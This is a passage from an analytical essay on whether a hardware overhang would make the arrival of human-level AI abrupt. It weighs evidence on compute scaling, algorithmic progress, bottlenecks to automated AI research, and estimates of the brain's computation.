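The hundredfold rise in spending is equivalent to between eleven and twelve years of chip progress at the current rate, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the doubling time. A rise of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, which would make them a hundred times higher in under four years. But if spending rises before the breakthrough, the money is presumably paying for earlier AI systems that somebody finds useful, which casts doubt on premise 4. If it rises afterwards, the project has to find a hundred times as much hardware at short notice, by renting it or by outbidding its current users.

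A large developer may not be able to find that much. The biggest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. The world total was around 20 million in the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. A project that needed all of Colossus 2 to run its first AI could therefore increase its computing capacity about thirteenfold by taking every AI chip in the world, or somewhat more as the total grows. Only a project that starts with 1% or less of the world's AI hardware could increase it a hundredfold.

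### What extra hardware buys

*Why early singularities are softer* assumes that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware. Under that assumption, an overhang of 64 means 64 times the effective intelligence.

Yudkowsky was more cautious in his 2008 essay on hard takeoff. For an AI that searches less wastefully than a chess computer but less cleverly than a person, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might speed up its progress only tenfold, which he said would still be quite a speedup. One curve that fits this guess makes the speedup the fourth root of the increase in hardware. On that curve, an overhang of 64 gives a speedup of 2.8, an overhang of 400 gives 4.5, and even 40,000 gives only 14. Many other curves fit equally well because Yudkowsky gave only one pair of numbers, which he offered as a "maybe".

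Chess shows why the returns might be so low. A program that searches through possible moves has to examine many more positions for each extra move it looks ahead. As Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, exponentially more computing therefore gives only a steady rise in search depth, and an apparently steady rise in Elo, the rating system for chess players. Better software raised ratings much more. He lists Deep Blue at a rating of around 2,700 with 11.8 billion FLOP/s, and the later Deep Rybka 3 at 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Rybka had about a fifth of the computing power, but given the rating gap, the Elo formula implies it would take about 95% of the points in a match.

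So the value of spare hardware depends on the algorithm that uses it. If the missing insight is an algorithm that gets far more out of each operation than chess search does, the returns to extra hardware could be much better than these examples suggest. But nobody can measure those returns until someone finds the algorithm, and evidence from current systems may not predict them well.

### More copies

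Running more copies is the easiest way to use spare hardware. Owners can start them in minutes, and for work that splits into separate jobs, such as translating 64 books, 64 copies get 64 times as much done as one. On one hard problem, extra copies may add little. Yudkowsky made this point by saying that four chimpanzees don't make one human. He added that only a very foolish boss would swap one programmer with ten years' experience for ten with one year each.

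The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about whether one big system beats several small ones of the same design. Yudkowsky himself thought that improvements in the brain's "software" almost certainly mattered far more than its size. AI Impacts also finds it unclear whether humans owe their success to better individual minds or to language, which lets groups share innovations. If sharing explains most of that success, copies of an AI that could pass on everything they learned might do much better together than chimpanzees do.

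Human science is a closer comparison, because AI research is the work that would matter most during a takeoff. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive, but he also suggests an alternative explanation, that science gets harder as it goes on. AI copies may not have the same social problems, but if science is getting harder, they would face the same difficulties as people. Chip-making had better returns. Intel's research investment grew exponentially, and the computing power of its processors grew even faster.

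Shulman and Sandberg explain the late arrival of the software partly by saying that research effort doesn't scale with the number of researchers. If that is right, it should also apply to thousands of copies of a human-level AI. The bottleneck that supports premise 1 therefore counts against premise 5, at least when the owners use the surplus to run extra copies that do AI research.

Suppose that a tenth of a research project consists of steps that extra workers can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, and that the rest divides perfectly. Then 64 copies finish the project about nine times as fast as one copy. With 6,400 copies, the speedup is about ten times, the most that any number of copies can achieve. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. On these assumptions, almost all the benefit comes from the first few dozen copies, so the difference between the small and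 large overhangs in the table matters very little.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the effect of automating AI research with a simulation that holds total computing hardware constant. It gives a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. Forethought warns readers not to trust the exact figures. The estimates also include the feedback in which better AI does better research, so they probably overstate what copies would achieve without it.

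### Faster copies

Running one copy faster avoids having to divide work among researchers. At 64 times human speed, an AI would do a year's thinking in under six days. Salamon (2011) counted this among the main reasons to expect a rapid transition, particularly if AI is software-limited.

The hardware trend supports extra speed less well than it supports extra copies. Yudkowsky noted that exponential growth in serial speed broke down in 2004, while transistor density kept rising. Later gains have come largely from doing more operations in parallel, so a 400-fold gain in operations per dollar is not a 400-fold gain in speed.

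To think faster, an AI has to divide each step among many chips, which then exchange results before the next step. If it spends half its time on that exchange, even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double its speed. An AI that thinks 64 times faster still has to wait for experiments and people, so it would gain most in mathematics or programming and least in work that depends on the physical world.

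### Larger systems

Using a larger system usually requires training it first, which takes time, and the overhang factor may greatly overstate how much larger the system can be. In the earlier example, machines that had just finished training a system could run 1,000 copies of it. But they couldn't train a system with 1,000 times the training compute in the same 100 days, because the first training run had already used every machine.

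The argument for large gains from size, as AI Impacts sets it out, starts from human brains. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as developing new theories in physics. Much larger differences in the size of artificial systems might therefore have dramatic effects. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only about 0.3, but he takes even that as evidence against the view that each ten-point gain in IQ would require doubling brain size.

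Recent AI models allow a rough estimate of how much progress extra training compute produces. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If extra training compute caused all of that rise, 64 times as much compute would produce about 2.6 years of progress at the recent rate, and 40,000 times as much would produce 6.6 years. These estimates are probably too high, because developers also improved their methods during those years. AI Impacts reports that jumps of more than about ten years of progress are rare in the history of technology, and even the largest overhang in the table is smaller than that.

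Part of the recent rise may come from running compute. The index began to climb at 14 points a year with the first reasoning models, which use more computation per answer because they work through a problem at length first. Models without this ability advanced by 6 points a year. The gap reflects both longer thinking and the new training that taught the models to use it, so we can't infer from it what extra running compute would do for an unchanged model.

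*The Price of Progress* (2025), which compares what AI models cost to run on standard tests, has a similar limitation. Much of the progress on advanced tests has required costlier models, so spending more on running AI does seem to buy better results. But the price of any given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a project that can spend 64 times as much as its rivals gets results they will be able to afford in roughly two to two and a half years. This lead is substantial but far smaller than a 64-fold gain in ability might suggest, and it assumes that a better, costlier model already exists for the project to run.

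Test scores may also be the wrong measure. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a deliberately cartoonish example in which more computing raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%. This looks like steady progress on a graph of accuracy, but the smaller model can do little more than write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. If usefulness works like that, the gains from spare hardware could be much larger than the index implies. Developers might not find out until they were close to human-level AI, because until then they could only observe how extra hardware affected easily measured abilities.

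## Is software the last thing missing?

A hardware surplus can build up only if computers become powerful enough for advanced AI before the software exists, and keep improving while researchers look for it. In 2010 the main evidence for this was Sandberg's point in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a matching rise in machine intelligence. But either a lack of ideas or a lack of computation could explain that.

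*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of language models. Over roughly a decade, the computation used to train them rose about ten-million-fold, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for about 62% of the combined gain and algorithms for 38%.

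Ability also rose sharply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that computation led the way is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. According to the summary in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems by hand, but since the 1950s, and more clearly since 2010, breakthroughs have more often come from simple algorithms that could use far more computation. By this account, methods began to work once there was enough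 computation to run them, so the hardware and software requirements were met together.

Researchers have since described the relationship with formulas called scaling laws, which show how a given model design's performance changes with inputs such as training compute. Sastry and colleagues report that spending on computation has reliably brought gains in ability.

Someone can accept all of this and still believe premise 1. Sutton drew his lesson from methods that eventually succeeded, and a scaling law applies only to the design researchers fitted it to. Neither rules out a better, undiscovered design that would have run well on 2010 computers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues from the example of the brain that an algorithm of this kind, needing little compute, exists but hasn't been found.

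### Finding algorithms on small computers

If researchers need large computers to discover an algorithm, better hardware also brings the discovery closer, so the algorithm and the hardware tend to arrive at about the same time. Hardware can accumulate for decades before the algorithm is found if the discovery takes only an idea and a modest machine.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, he added up the operations in the original publication's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Limiting experiments to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the improvements, as would limiting hardware to eight H100 chips.

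The transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, took little computation to discover. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the experiments in their 2017 paper, on one machine with eight chips. A single H800 GPU running at its peak rate could repeat those computations in about eleven hours.

Nine of the 36 improvements used hardly any operations, because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, a method of spreading a large model across many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

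Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the improvements built on, and later work to confirm that they worked in bigger models. The search therefore used more computation than these totals, although researchers with less hardware would also have used it more carefully. Among improvements that used a significant amount of computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If that continues to 2028, the median improvement will take 10^24 FLOP, still well below the training compute of the largest models of 2025.

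Whether an algorithm looks useful on a small computer is a separate question from how many resources it took to find. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that the transformer replaced. Adding estimates from other publications brought the total to less than 100, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had found.

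Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. At the scale of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a transformer. They extrapolated this to 352 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text saved another factor of 3.7. The transformer and this rule together made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

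The extrapolation is long, because their transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and they fitted their curves to runs starting at 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 figure. It also greatly affects estimates of how much the transformer contributed to past progress. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a sevenfold saving, or about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%, because they let the saving grow with scale.

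Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar pattern in a smaller test. They trained a simple language model at two sizes. The improvements they expected to work at any scale together cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The improvements they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline at the larger size.

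A researcher with a small computer can invent something like the transformer and have little reason to think it important, because its value appears only when somebody can afford to try it on a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computation can therefore delay the discovery of good algorithms as well as their use. Such ideas don't produce an overhang, which requires an idea that is hard to think of but works well on hardware that has been cheap for years.

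Their figures also suggest that more computation could have replaced the ideas that did arrive. The improvements they could account for up to 2023 reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3,360. An LSTM would then need about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 2023 transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, which is less than the largest training runs of 2025 used. Training budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so researchers without those ideas would have caught up in a little under six years. This estimate is too favorable to the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time and would make poor use of thousands of chips. But it suggests that missing ideas in language modelling would have delayed progress by years, while the overhang argument requires a missing idea that no affordable amount of computation can replace.

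### Whether hardware accumulates during the wait

Recent growth in AI hardware seems to make premise 2 easy to accept. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Six years at that rate would multiply the supply by nearly 1,300.

But most of that growth comes from spending. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, spending must rise about 2.2-fold a year to account for the rest. Companies spend that money because AI already does things that customers and investors value. If the software were stuck, as premise 1 supposes, they would have much less reason to keep buying. With a constant budget, six years of better chips would give a project about eleven times as much computing power.

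Demand from outside AI could also keep chips improving, as it did between 1970 and 2010, when Sandberg's billionfold gain averaged about 23-fold every six years. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable if the surplus is ten or twenty times what one copy needs. A surplus of a thousand times would probably require a much longer wait or an AI boom, and it is hard to see how a boom could last if the software did not improve. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of computing even if AI keeps improving.

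### Automated researchers on fixed hardware

Sandberg expected software to come last partly because he thought adding researchers wouldn't speed up the search much. AI systems that do research would test that assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that AI carries out under broad human direction grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The dispute is over what happens if that share reaches 100% and the supply of chips stays the same.

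Eth and Davidson think recursive self-improvement could then make software progress faster and faster. But good ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress down. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the returns to research effort. On the simplest assumptions, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If software quality doubled every six months while research effort doubled every nine, r would be 1.5. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

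Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between roughly eight months for training, which leaves out improvements made after training, and roughly four months for running a model, which partly reflects cheaper hardware. They compare software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that r is probably above 1.

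Chan and colleagues work through the consequences with a standard model from the economics of innovation:

rate of software improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much more labour speeds up research. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

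They average published estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Infinitely many doublings would take less than 19 months in total, so the formula must break down before then.

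The estimated λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make research go 2.6 times as fast. Sandberg's argument, like most experience of research, suggests that it should go less than twice as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years in which computation was also growing rapidly, which likely explains the high value. The model probably attributes to researchers some progress that came from more computation, and that would make r too high for a world in which hardware stays fixed. The estimates of r are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals that extend well below 1 in two of the three areas. But they leave out other factors, such as improvements made after the main training run, that would push r up.

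Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback more directly. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although they think it has been strengthening.

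### The ceiling near thirty

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments use chips. If the chips are all busy, extra researchers may only produce a longer queue of untested ideas. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson takes this to be the best objection to his view and states it with a formula that economists use for production from labour and capital:

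Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, all measured relative to the present. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and neither is much use without the other.

Suppose K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so the bracket falls towards ½ and Y rises towards (½)^−5, which is 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could then make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. The formula gives the following speeds for other amounts of labour and values of ρ.

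| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI had made the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

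Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that such estimates of ρ apply to AI research. They are hard to make accurately, and they usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI might increase research labour a thousandfold or more. They also mostly cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Davidson expects fast-thinking AIs to reorganise research in days or weeks.

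The estimates also account for extra workers but not for better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company rather than the typical one. The median answer was six times. He also argues that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers also have several routes to better AI, some needing little computation, and can choose whichever has the weakest bottleneck.

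Finally, Davidson finds the ceilings implausibly low. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely speed up software progress more than tenfold by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping bad ones early. He admits that this is a judgement about researchers nobody has observed, and that somebody who takes the bottleneck seriously could accept a ceiling of ten.

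The ceiling also depends on the two weights of 0.5 in the formula, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. If computing power had a weight of 0.7, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 6. With a weight of 0.3, it would be over 400. Nobody has measured the weight for AI research under conditions like these, so a ceiling of 30 only illustrates how a bottleneck would work.

The strongest reply to Davidson's point that experiments will need less compute is that small experiments may not reveal what works in the largest models. If researchers need experiments near the size of the latest model, more efficient algorithms don't help, because developers use the same gains to build a larger model. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier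 experiments anyone could run. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this answer, since much of the measured improvement may have come from the growth in computation.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in their title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much research computing each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means the inputs can replace each other well enough to avoid a hard ceiling.

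Their first estimate was 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for AI researchers to speed up progress. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the latest model instead of raw computing power. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Data from the same companies therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

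There were only 27 observations. For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs, which implies a ratio of research to training computing of about nine to one instead of one to three. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little evidence that it did.

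More recent work hasn't resolved the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing bottlenecks as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated AI research, deliberately omits experimental bottlenecks. Better data would have to come from AI companies, which could publish how much they spend on experiments of different sizes.

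Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute (the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Forethought's simulation, which gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year, uses a ρ of exactly 0. If Davidson's range is right, the simulation probably somewhat overestimates the speed of progress, though the table suggests that a ρ of −0.2 makes little difference until research labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

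### Unused potential in existing chips

Everyone who expects a software-only acceleration believes that better software could get much more out of today's chips. For its simulation, Forethought assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research would leave room for efficiency to improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten. If training that AI took 10^28 FLOP, about the first four would make training as efficient as human learning. The rest would come from better data and learning methods than people have, and Forethought admits that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

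This belief is closely related to the hardware overhang, but it concerns how many copies of a later, better design the chips could run. Even if the first design needed every chip its makers own, giving an overhang factor of one, a millionfold gain in running efficiency would let the same chips run a million copies of an equally capable system. An inefficient first design undermines premise 3 of the overhang argument, but it leaves more room for later software to improve efficiency.

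The two surpluses become available at different speeds. Owners can start spare copies in minutes, but finding each efficiency improvement takes experiments and time. The computing bottleneck is therefore a far greater threat to the software-only acceleration than to the initial burst of copies.

Both surpluses might exist at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a day's work, the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way and assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models do. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the figure would be 20,000.

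### When hardware and software trade off smoothly

The overhang argument keeps hardware and software separate, but Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework multiplies them into a single quantity, effective compute. More chips and better algorithms can therefore substitute for each other at any stage. Forethought notes that this earlier model includes research on chips, growing investment in them, and AI that automates only part of the work.

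Recent growth rates illustrate the effect on premise 1. Forethought estimates that effective compute in AI development has risen about tenfold a year and assumes that half of the progress comes from software. Hardware and software then each contribute a factor of about 3.2 a year. If human-level AI needs 1,000 times the present effective compute, it would arrive in three years with both growing at these rates, or in six years with either one growing alone.

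More of either input would be enough in this example, so neither is the last thing missing. The developers train the system as soon as the product of the two inputs is large enough, using all the hardware they can afford, so no surplus builds up while they wait for an idea. They can still run many copies on the machines that did the training, but a late idea doesn't increase that number. An unexpected algorithm that is ten times as efficient brings the date forward by one year. This model would produce Sandberg's late and very sharp transition only if the algorithm improved efficiency by many factors of ten at once.

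Partial automation makes progress even smoother. If AI takes over research tasks gradually, it speeds up both chip and algorithm design before it can do all of the research, and the first system that can do all of it follows others that could do most of it.

The framework's weak point is its assumption that hardware and software always substitute for each other at a steady rate. Gundlach and colleagues found that using a transformer instead of an LSTM was worth about eight times as much computation in one comparison and, by their extrapolation, hundreds of times as much at a larger scale, so an algorithm's value isn't a fixed multiple. The rate also comes from improvements to neural networks that already worked. If human-level AI needs something these networks lack at any size, more chips can't make up for it, and hardware would keep improving until somebody found the missing piece, as Shulman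 and Sandberg supposed.

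## How much hardware would the first working design need?

Even if the algorithms come last, after a long wait, there is a hardware surplus only if the first working program needs much less hardware than its developers can get. Forecasters can't measure the needs of a program that doesn't exist yet, so they start from the human brain, the one system that certainly has human-level intelligence, and estimate how much computing would reproduce what it does.

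### Estimating the brain's computation

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises an attempt to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any mental task that a person can perform. Carlsmith did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted the estimate for its AI forecasts. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

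Carlsmith gives most weight to adding up what the brain's cells do. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, which pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of how one spike affects the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 for complications, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, happens to give the same range.

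He thinks learning plausibly fits within this budget too, though he is less sure. He also expects the brain's other signalling mechanisms to add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise. But the neuroscience is unsettled, and scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Another approach, which Moravec used, is to estimate the computing power needed to imitate part of the brain and scale up to the whole. Moravec started from the retina's detection of edges and movement, but Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith also scaled up from image recognition. A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do takes 10^9 FLOP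 per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. To extend this to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the brain does similar work and how far the network falls short of human vision. His middling guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

Physics puts a rough upper limit on the brain's computation, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain might not work through ordinary FLOPs at all, so this isn't a strict limit, but several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that the brain does far less. His last method compares how much information the brain and computers can move around. He only reports other people's estimates from this method, and they vary widely, from 10^14 FLOP/s or less in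 one case to at least 10^16 in another.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so his central figure is about one chip. The table shows how many copies could run on Colossus 2 and on the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at several of his values.

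| Computing power per copy | Copies on Colossus 2 | Copies on the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 150 million | 2 billion |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.5 million | 20 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 15,000 | 200,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 or 2 | 20 |

These counts assume peak speed and ignore memory limits, which would probably reduce the counts in the top row most. Even so, the biggest data centre could very likely run thousands of copies of a program as efficient as a brain.

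Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the limits of a brain estimate. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only one you know of has 100,000 bricks. That many is enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and a beginner might use ten million. Similarly, a brain estimate puts an upper limit on the hardware the best design needs, but no upper or lower limit on what the first design needs.

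### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes (2025) makes the boldest case that the first working design will need little hardware, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects human-level AI to need about one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run at human speed.

Byrnes bases his case that such an algorithm exists on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and repeats across 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". He concludes that this core is still undiscovered, because neuroscientists have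 dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works and nobody has turned any of them into a program that does what a cortex does.

One objection is that somebody would already have found so valuable an algorithm. Byrnes concedes that in technologies with extreme profit potential, sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare. He offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions, and adds that a million-dollar prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The suitcase example is weak, because luggage makers weren't spending billions of dollars a year searching for a better design. The cortex is much better evidence, as Byrnes himself says.

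Byrnes defended the hardware figure earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but prefers the lower values, 10^14 synapses and a firing rate near 0.1 per second. He allows 1 FLOP for each arriving spike. He then divides by another large factor, perhaps 100, because engineers who understand an algorithm can write it directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. He admits that he gives no justification for the size of this factor.

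He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. Less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card already on sale when he wrote, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

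The memory estimate is the less certain half of the calculation. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card can hold, and reading it all once would take a tenth of a second, but he kept his overall probabilities. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI forecasting, thinks that training such a system would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory. In a discussion of his essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell also counts the claim that AGI needs massive training compute as a successful prediction. Still, 1,000 cards is only 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster.

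Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough for an AI that does science as well as John von Neumann did, three years after people widely know how to build one. By then engineers would have spent years improving the design, whereas premise 3 concerns the first one that works. The first doubt he lists is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. In that case the first working design would need a data centre, even though a better one might need only a single PC.

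Byrnes partly closed this gap in 2025. He expects developers to do the easy efficiency work before their system looks important, since nobody would sit through a year-long training run when a few months' work could make it much shorter. That seems right for a small group with few chips, but it only helps if they reach a working design before the groups with a hundred thousand chips. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. The existence of brains proves that an efficient design is possible, but it gives little reason to expect researchers to find one before they find a wasteful design.

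Other forecasters expected human-level AI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high. He suggested that an easier definition of human parity might explain part of the difference, because a huge language model might meet it by brute force. At the forecasters' figure, Colossus 2 could run about 5,000 copies. The first version would presumably need more computing power, but the forecast doesn't include a figure for it.

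Yudkowsky has gone much further in the other direction. He once said in a discussion that he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995. He thought that getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand, so this is a guess about the final limit and hardly bears on the first design. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more useful comparison in 2018. He said that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any person at chess, and that it is at least conceivable that a crow-sized intelligence built for science would outdo human scientists. If that is right, even a clumsy first design could use less computation than the human brain, if it were built for the right job.

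### How much computing old programs wasted

Past software gives some idea of how inefficient first designs are. Chess is the easiest case, because Elo ratings allow comparisons across decades.

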